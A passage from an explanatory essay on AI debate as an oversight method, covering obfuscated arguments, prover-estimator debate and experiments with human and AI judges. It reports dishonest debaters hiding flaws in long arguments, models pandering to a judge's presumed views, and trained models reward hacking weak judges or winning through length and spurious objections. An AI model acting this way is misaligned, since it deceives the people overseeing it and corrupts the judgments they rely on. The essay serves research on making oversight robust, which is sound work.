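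Her loss doesn't show which number is wrong. She can lower the first to 0.5 or the second to 0.3, and either change protects her from a sure loss. Her neighbour gives rain 0.05 and no rain 0.95 in the middle of a monsoon. His numbers are coherent, so nobody, including the bookmaker, can be sure of winning money from him. But his numbers are almost certainly wrong, and someone who has seen the forecast can expect to win.

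The woman can also refuse to bet and say she was speaking loosely, but an AI debater can't avoid commitment this way if the rules make its score depend on the numbers it gives.

### An error somewhere in the argument

After cross-examination had dealt with ambiguous wording, dishonest players in the debates about physics could still win by building a long argument that contained a fatal error. Neither side could find the error, although both knew it must be there. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

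To build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, a debater picks a statement that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the statement supports the answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected many plausible falsehoods that it may assume.

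Barnes's clearest example depends on the fact that we can know a number is not prime without knowing what divides it. If an odd number p is prime, 2 raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 15, 2 raised to the power 14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers, and some widely used encryption depends on this difficulty.

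Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit product of two large primes is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these subclaims is false. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that the number is composite, so they can know that one subclaim is false, but the honest debater would have to start factoring the number to say which one.

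Under the usual rules, the critic has to choose a subclaim to dispute. The honest debater can only guess, so 99 times out of 100 it disputes a true statement and loses. If its opponent then divides the chosen range into 100 smaller ones, the chance of ending up at the error falls to 1 in 10,000. A system trained under these rules would learn to obfuscate.

The judge could instead let the critic claim that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say this about any long argument, including a sound one. The honest side's case rests on a proof that the test is reliable, and its opponent can claim that a step must be wrong without knowing which. If the judge checks a few steps, the steps will always be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

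Barnes and Christiano don't expect prime numbers themselves to cause trouble. The honest side could explain that errors in the proof of a test are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In their physics debates, however, they could not see this difference between honest and obfuscated arguments. They concluded that we can trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. That is the case when the argument is not too long, or when only a large number of mistakes would make it fail.

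This leaves out much of what experts know. An experienced doctor may rightly be 90 per cent confident of a diagnosis but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

### Asking for a probability instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the defence is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

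1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, taking them in order and allowing for how the earlier ones turned out.
4. After each estimate, a computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability. It then works out whether the claim would be true if the draws were correct. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
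5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and its probability.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a human to judge, the judge's verdict replaces the draws.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

Step 4 checks the estimator's probabilities against one another. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and the claim is true exactly when two subclaims are both true. It gives the first subclaim 0.8, and the second 0.75 if the first is true. These estimates imply a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for the claim, so a prover that had called 0.9 too high gains 0.3 on average. A bookmaker could exploit the same mismatch after seeing every price, but the prover must say whether the claim's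 estimate is too high or too low before it sees the estimates for the subclaims.

### A hundred subclaims at 0.99

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.99.

The prover now has to pick one and say in which direction 0.99 is wrong. If it says "too low", it is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but the other time it loses 0.99. Its average gain is

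0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover does no better by saying "too high". Under the old rule it would have won 99 debates out of 100, but to gain on average under this one, it would have to know something about the subclaims that the estimator does not. If it knew which subclaim was false, it could gain 0.99 by picking that one and saying "too high", but doing so would expose the flaw in its own argument.

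The estimator must also keep its numbers consistent. It knows that the whole claim is false and gives it 0. If it treated the subclaims as unrelated, it would in effect give the claim about 0.37, like the chance of a flawless book in the preface example, and a prover that had called 0 too low would collect the difference. So it has to allow for the fact that one subclaim is false. Each time a subclaim comes out true, the false one must be among fewer that remain, and the probability that all 100 are true is

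99/100 × 98/99 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0.

These linked estimates change with the draws, so the estimate for the subclaim the prover picks may not be exactly 0.99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the estimator's likely error at about 1 in 100 here, and at no more than 1 in 10,000 if the prover hides the flaw among another 100 subclaims in the next round.

### What each side can be sure of

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a separate result for each side. An honest prover that can answer every subquestion, and whose argument is stable, can expect a payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n on nearly all questions, however powerful the estimator is. Here n is the length of the question in bits and ε is a small allowance for error.

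For any prover, there is also an honest estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to about its share of correct answers divided by n. A prover that is right 60 per cent of the time gets at most about 0.6/n, plus a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. This limit holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated or unstable. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, because an honest prover may lose without it, but doesn't need it to be safe, because a dishonest prover still gains nothing by obfuscating.

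The guarantee for the estimator concerns averages over many questions, so a particular verdict can be wrong. The proof builds the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover could distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true ones. Nobody can carry out these corrections, because they require knowing the truth. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training has to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

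In the paper's formula, the computing power the estimator needs also grows with 2 raised to twice the number of subclaims in a round. For 100 subclaims this factor is about 10⁶⁰, so the theorem is practical only for short lists of subclaims. The estimator in the example needs far less because it has no information that distinguishes one subclaim from another.

### Sound arguments that lose

Now suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the prover knows it. A dishonest estimator can give the same answers as before, 0.99 for each subclaim and 0 for the whole. The prover can object that 0.99 is too low, but it gains only about 0.01 from this, even though the estimator's answer to the main question is as wrong as it could be.

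The stability condition excludes arguments of this kind by requiring that small errors about the parts make only a small difference to the whole. In the paper's main definition, if every probability changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρ × ε, where ρ is below 1.

A mathematical proof with 100 indispensable lines fails this test, however sound it is. A conclusion that rests on a majority of many studies can pass, because a few mistaken studies would not overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the test to how scientists who combine published studies leave out one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes.

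A prover can make a fragile argument stable by supporting each judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent. If fifty newspapers copied one press release, they may all repeat the same error, and the vote can produce a false answer. Independence therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness when a prover uses voting.

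Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the paper in July 2026. The corrected proofs measure stability by how much a split can multiply errors, and they allow ρ to be greater than 1. The difference from the main definition matters when an estimator links its errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and all of them do. An estimator gives a 0.1 chance that all 99 are wrong together. Its probabilities for each paper and for the claim are all off by 0.1, so the error has not shrunk.

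The main definition doesn't cover this estimator, because the definition limits the error in each probability given the earlier draws. Once one paper comes out wrong, this estimator assigns probability 1 to the rest being wrong too. The proofs cover this case by using each paper's overall probability and multiplying the rewards by ρ from one round to the next. This lowers the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds before the final check. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096.

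### When consistent numbers are wrong

The prover argues from the estimator's commitments much as the resident argued from the councillor's. It needs no probabilities of its own, and it gains whenever it correctly predicts that the probability the estimator gave a claim will clash with those it gives the claim's parts. The estimator can't take back a probability once the prover has challenged it. The prover must also stand by its answer, the way it split the claim, and its statement that the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

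An estimator can be consistent and still wrong. It could assign a true claim a probability of 0 and choose its later probabilities to match, round after round, and comparing its probabilities would not reveal the mistake. Only the last step does, when a person judges whether one simple claim is true. This criticism is external because the estimator has not accepted the person's verdict in advance.

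The rewards reflect how much depends on this check. If ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the rules in the main text make each round worth 80 times as much as the one before. An honest prover that has lost small amounts to a consistent liar can therefore win them all back at the end. But this game needs somebody to check the facts, which the bookmaker never has to do. If people tend to make the same mistake when they check, both systems will learn to go along with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic human errors for later work.

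### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments with simpler rules. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If the other debater, Bob, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random for further debate.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, and that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks at random from her two-thirds, so each pick has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one of her mistakes. Twenty independent picks would all miss at most about 3 times in 1,000. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one mistake overturns the majority, and Bob might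 have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore count such a narrow majority as a loss for her.

Bob has to understand the argument's structure well enough to work out where to look and how often, but he doesn't need to know which papers are wrong. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other debater does. In the earlier protocol, this held only on average and required the estimator to adapt to a particular prover.

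They measure sensitivity by a number that is 4 in the two-thirds example and 100 for a conclusion that needs all of 100 subclaims. The number of repetitions Bob needs grows with this number raised to the power of the number of rounds. For the two-thirds example, that power is about 1,000 after five rounds, whereas with 99 papers per round there would be about 9.5 billion endpoints to check one by one. Repeatedly halving a long proof does not avoid the limit. Each halving has a sensitivity of only 2, but ten successive halvings give 1,024, which is also the number of pieces they produce.

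Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions and reading their answers. A substantially better protocol would have to use information about how people reach their judgements. So the 2020 problem remains for fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put "avoiding obfuscation" in their title, but in the abstract they claim only to mitigate it, which is more accurate.

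In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much a judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits she must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, she must read at least about 20 bits, because each bit she reads can at most double the number of places she might look next, and 20 doublings make about a million. Choosing at random where to look would save her very little. They also prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the class that AI debate could already settle in theory, the number of bits she must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

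Like the earlier PSPACE result, these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could not factor a 617-digit number, so the judge might read her 20 bits and learn only that one step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

### Training and the safety case

Researchers have trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using long multiple-choice problems whose answers they knew. The training did not work as the theory suggested, and they think the small scale of the experiment was only part of the reason. They traced the failures to assumptions in the theorems that the models did not satisfy, and to a mismatch between the theorems' guarantees and the way training gradually adjusts a model. One possible difficulty is that the rules give a tiny reward for a correct initial answer compared with the rewards in the final round. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via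 Debate* (2026) argues more generally that research on overseeing powerful AI systems should centre on learning.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out the other conditions for relying on AI debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human judgements, and some guarantee that training explores enough of what the model could do. Buhl and colleagues argue that debate would then reward the behaviour people want. To show that the model has learned that behaviour, they add continued training while the system is in use, which they claim is enough only where the stakes are low.

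The restriction is appropriate because the guarantee is about averages. If the guarantee's conditions hold and training succeeds, prover-estimator debate yields a prover that is wrong on at most about a 4ε fraction of questions, or 4 per cent if ε is 0.01. A research group could accept that error rate in an assistant whose mistakes are discovered and used in further training, but it would be far too high for a system where a single wrong answer could do lasting damage.

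## Whose premises AI debaters argue from before a judge

In prover-estimator debate, a person makes the final judgment, so a debater rewarded for winning could gain a great deal from any mistake that people make consistently.

Suppose the town settles the golf grant by a public vote, and the resident cares only about winning. The councillor's old speeches help her only if voters mind that he contradicted himself. She would do better to find out what the voters already believe and argue from that, as she might with her conservative neighbour. If most of them play golf, she may prefer to change sides. Her premises are then the voters' commitments, or her guesses about them, and she need not share these premises, just as she did not share the councillor's rule.

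An AI debater is in a similar position, because the judge decides its reward and its opponent never concedes. By Whately's distinction, an argument from the judge's beliefs shows only what she is bound to admit. A debater can therefore use a false belief of hers to win with a wrong answer, unless its opponent persuades her to give up that belief.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested what four language models would do if they could choose their side. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a pupil who has had a hard time. They asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. For each question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with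 the model. For example, a model that put duty before retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice.

When the researchers told the models to convince this judge, the models often chose the judge's side over their own. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their earlier views. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage pandering. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often when they argued alone, but o3 and GPT-4o did so more often in debates. The researchers only instructed these models to win. Training that rewards winning would presumably make them pander more.

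The models nevertheless won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the researchers had told the actual judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, to stay objective, so a debater that changed sides to please a judge described as a vigilante was arguing before a neutral one. The results therefore can't show whether pandering would have worked on a judge who held the described views.

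The neutral judge probably also had opinions. When debaters spoke simultaneously, it judged each question 24 times, with different models on each side, and chose the same answer 84.5 per cent of the time on average. Most language models would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. If the debaters and the judge shared that answer, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's.

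Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing which side their author believed, and rated the ones that went against the author's belief as clearer and more relevant. So the quality of the arguments does not explain why the models won with their own beliefs. They may have won partly because the judge already held those beliefs.

### Human judges with beliefs of their own

AI debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, and several variations on debate, with 507 human judges. The questions were about developments in science and technology that few of the judges knew much about. About half the judges held a true general belief about their topic and the rest held a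 false one, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, for example that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or that it only explored the idea. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no improvement.

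The gain from debate is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges. This group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so judges who guessed again after the debate would have improved by almost nine points on average. In three other versions of the experiment, judges started within two points of 50 per cent. Their scores rose in all three after they read a debate, by between 4 and 11 points, although none of these gains was statistically significant by itself.

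One of the three versions tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, a judge who had read about American policy might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, but the result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for the 58.4 per cent figure (49 to 67 per cent) includes chance.

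The rules made the debater with the false statement argue from a false general belief, so a judge who held that belief heard it defended. But the debaters did not know what any judge believed and could not find out, so the debater could not adapt its case to a receptive judge. The experiment shows that debate can correct people when the debaters don't know what those people believe. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts would know something about judges' beliefs.

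In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream opinions about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

| Judges' views | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
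| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most. These judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which the main analysis does not count as significant. Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points, and the gap was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their scores. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 39.5 per cent of sessions.

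Hearing both sides seems to have helped mainstream judges keep correct answers. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions.

Rahman and colleagues also instructed AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After debate, these judges were right about 78.5 per cent of the COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without these instructions. Rahman and colleagues tested climate change claims only with AI judges, so their results for people are limited to COVID-19.

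### When the judge is a weaker model

Some of the best results for AI debate come from experiments in which the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, then argued over the answer to a comprehension question. More persuasive debaters led judges to the correct answer more often. Trying to win can favor the truth in this setting because debaters have to support their answers with something from the story, which usually offers more support for the right one. Human judges outperformed AI judges in every format.

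An AI judge that already knows most of the answers has less to gain. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, just short of statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The researchers also gave some AI judges a false general belief to start from. With this belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right specific statement 13 per cent of the time before the debates and 8 per cent after hearing both sides. This may be partly because it was instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it heard good reasons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had similar instructions, improved overall.

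*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation of when debate helps a weaker AI judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic say whether it agreed, and a weaker model judge the solution. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, debate made the judge better than consultancy did at telling right solutions from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights both equally. In the other two, debate made no difference.

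Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy. Once a critic had spoken, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge mostly summarised the objection as if it were testimony. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a judge who takes the critic's word for everything can do no better than the critic.

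### Tactics that work for either side

Debaters can also exploit habits of judgement unrelated to the subject. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues rewrote debates about detective stories so that one side used one of four tactics: fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information, arguing with fallacies such as the straw man, using jargon, or speaking at length. They gave each tactic to the side with the right suspect in some debates and to the other side in others.

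Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. Each tactic moved verdicts in the same direction, by 7 to 11 points, but none of these individual effects was statistically significant. The researchers had kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a debater that used these tactics at random would probably gain less, though a trained debater would not choose at random.

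Only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the side that was using a tactic. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. The opponent might therefore do better by pointing the tactic out. This experiment can't show whether that would help, because Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never responded to the tactic.

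Speaking order may matter too. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each of the four stories was always debated in the same order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models when the debaters took turns. The second speaker had read the first one's speech and had the last word. When debaters write simultaneously, as in the later experiments with people, neither has this advantage.

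### Training debaters to win

The debaters in those experiments on pandering and tactics had not been trained on their wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model, Alice, to answer mathematics questions, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Such training often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in how its work is scored. Alice soon produced wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

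The researchers then added a critic, Bob. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 per cent without a critic. A model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points. Where nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. (Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, which might explain part of the delay in hacking, though less easily the higher peak.)

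Bob also found a weakness in the judge, through trial and error and without any description of the judge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, presumably including many in which Alice was right. Walton would call the judge's preference for longer critiques a "dark-side" commitment, since the judge never stated it and showed it only in its conduct.

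Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer restored the balance, but it also prevented Bob from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they made the judge even weaker, hacking began sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for this.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar arrangement, which Kenton and colleagues describe. Their answering model became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Their questions were also easier, and the model could answer most of them before training began. This may have contributed, because a critic that is rewarded only for winning has to invent a fault whenever the answer is correct.

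### Would a jury help?

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris and two colleagues call for ways to stop debaters from exploiting judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's group argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury with varied members might reduce the risk.

The members of a jury need to differ enough that no false argument works on most of them. If seven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 71 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. And if a debater finds an argument that fools each judge 60 per cent of the time, even independently, the majority is right only 29 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

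Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When people judged separately and their votes were combined, group accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before debate to 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after debate to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their verdicts further.

With AI judges, none of the methods significantly improved accuracy from before the debate to the final verdict, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion among copies of one model favoured the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent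 in those with seven judges.

The models on those varied panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped. And the debaters weren't looking for an argument that would fool the whole panel, which is the danger Voudouris and colleagues have in mind.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of a contradiction?

None of these studies separates the effect of exposing an opponent's contradiction from the effect of debate as a whole. In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears evidence for the other answer, and an opponent corrects false claims and may also point out contradictions. When judges do better after debate, any of these differences could be the reason.

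*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closest, because it isolates a single critique. In the combinations where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether they saw only the critic's opening objection or the full debate. Later exchanges added nothing measurable. Some objections may have exposed a contradiction, for instance between a rule the first model proposed for a puzzle and the grid it drew. Others relied on outside facts, such as an input that makes a program fail. The researchers did not compare the two kinds.

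The result is slight evidence against the idea that debate helps a judge mainly by exposing contradictions. A debater usually needs a few speeches before it contradicts itself, so removing the later exchanges should have made the judge do worse if contradictions mattered much. But these debaters had not been trained to catch each other's contradictions, and they could not question earlier copies of their opponents, as cross-examination would allow.

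The method that Liu and colleagues used for rhetorical tactics could settle the question. Researchers could write four versions of the same debate:

| | Opponent says nothing about it | Opponent alleges a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Debater contradicts itself | Do judges notice unaided? | Does exposure help? |
| Debater is consistent | Comparison | Does a false accusation work? |

They would need to do this both for debaters with the right answer and for those with the wrong one. Otherwise they would learn that exposing a contradiction wins debates, but not whether it leads judges to the truth.

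### What a judge may infer from a contradiction

A judge who hears that a debater has contradicted itself should first check that it has. Suppose that exactly one debater is right and she has no idea which. Suppose also that debaters contradict themselves in 60 per cent of debates when they are wrong and in 10 per cent when they are right, and that their opponents *always* allege a contradiction, inventing one if necessary. If she believes every allegation, she learns nothing, because she would hear one in either case. If she sees through three-quarters of the invented ones, then an allegation she accepts raises the probability that the accused debater is wrong from 0.5 to

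(0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25) / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.68.

If she sees through all of them, it rises to about 0.86. How much she learns from a contradiction therefore depends on her own checking as well as on the debaters, and some of the weak AI judges stopped doing their own checking when a critic appeared.

She should then ask whether the debater's answer depends on the statements that clash. A debater that gives two different times for a murder may still have accused the right suspect. The conflict is more serious if a debater cites a study as finding surgical masks better than cloth ones and later says the same study found no difference. The judge can cross out the conflicting statements and see how much of the case is left.

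A contradiction also gives the judge a reason to trust the debater's word less. This matters a great deal when only the debaters can read the story, because she depends on their word, but very little when she can run the program herself. Either way, the contradiction doesn't show that the opponent is trustworthy, since the opponent may have avoided contradicting itself only by saying less or being vaguer.

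The judge's verdict may also serve as a reward in training. If she then considers only which answer is right, a critic gains nothing by exposing a bad argument for a correct answer, and debaters have little reason to stop using such arguments. But if she penalizes every contradiction, debaters can avoid penalties by making fewer definite claims, and critics will look for slips that are irrelevant to the answer.

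A judge needs to be most careful when a debater shows that its opponent's answer contradicts one of her own beliefs. This shows only that the answer and her belief cannot both be true, though it may seem more convincing than a contradiction within the opponent's case because she already accepts one of the two statements. For example, if she thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, the correct statement about American policy will conflict with her belief, and a debater can win by reminding her of it. She should reject the statement only if her reasons for the belief are better than the reasons she has heard for the statement. If the rules let her ask questions, she can tell both debaters what she believes and have them argue about it directly, although this also tells them how to please her.
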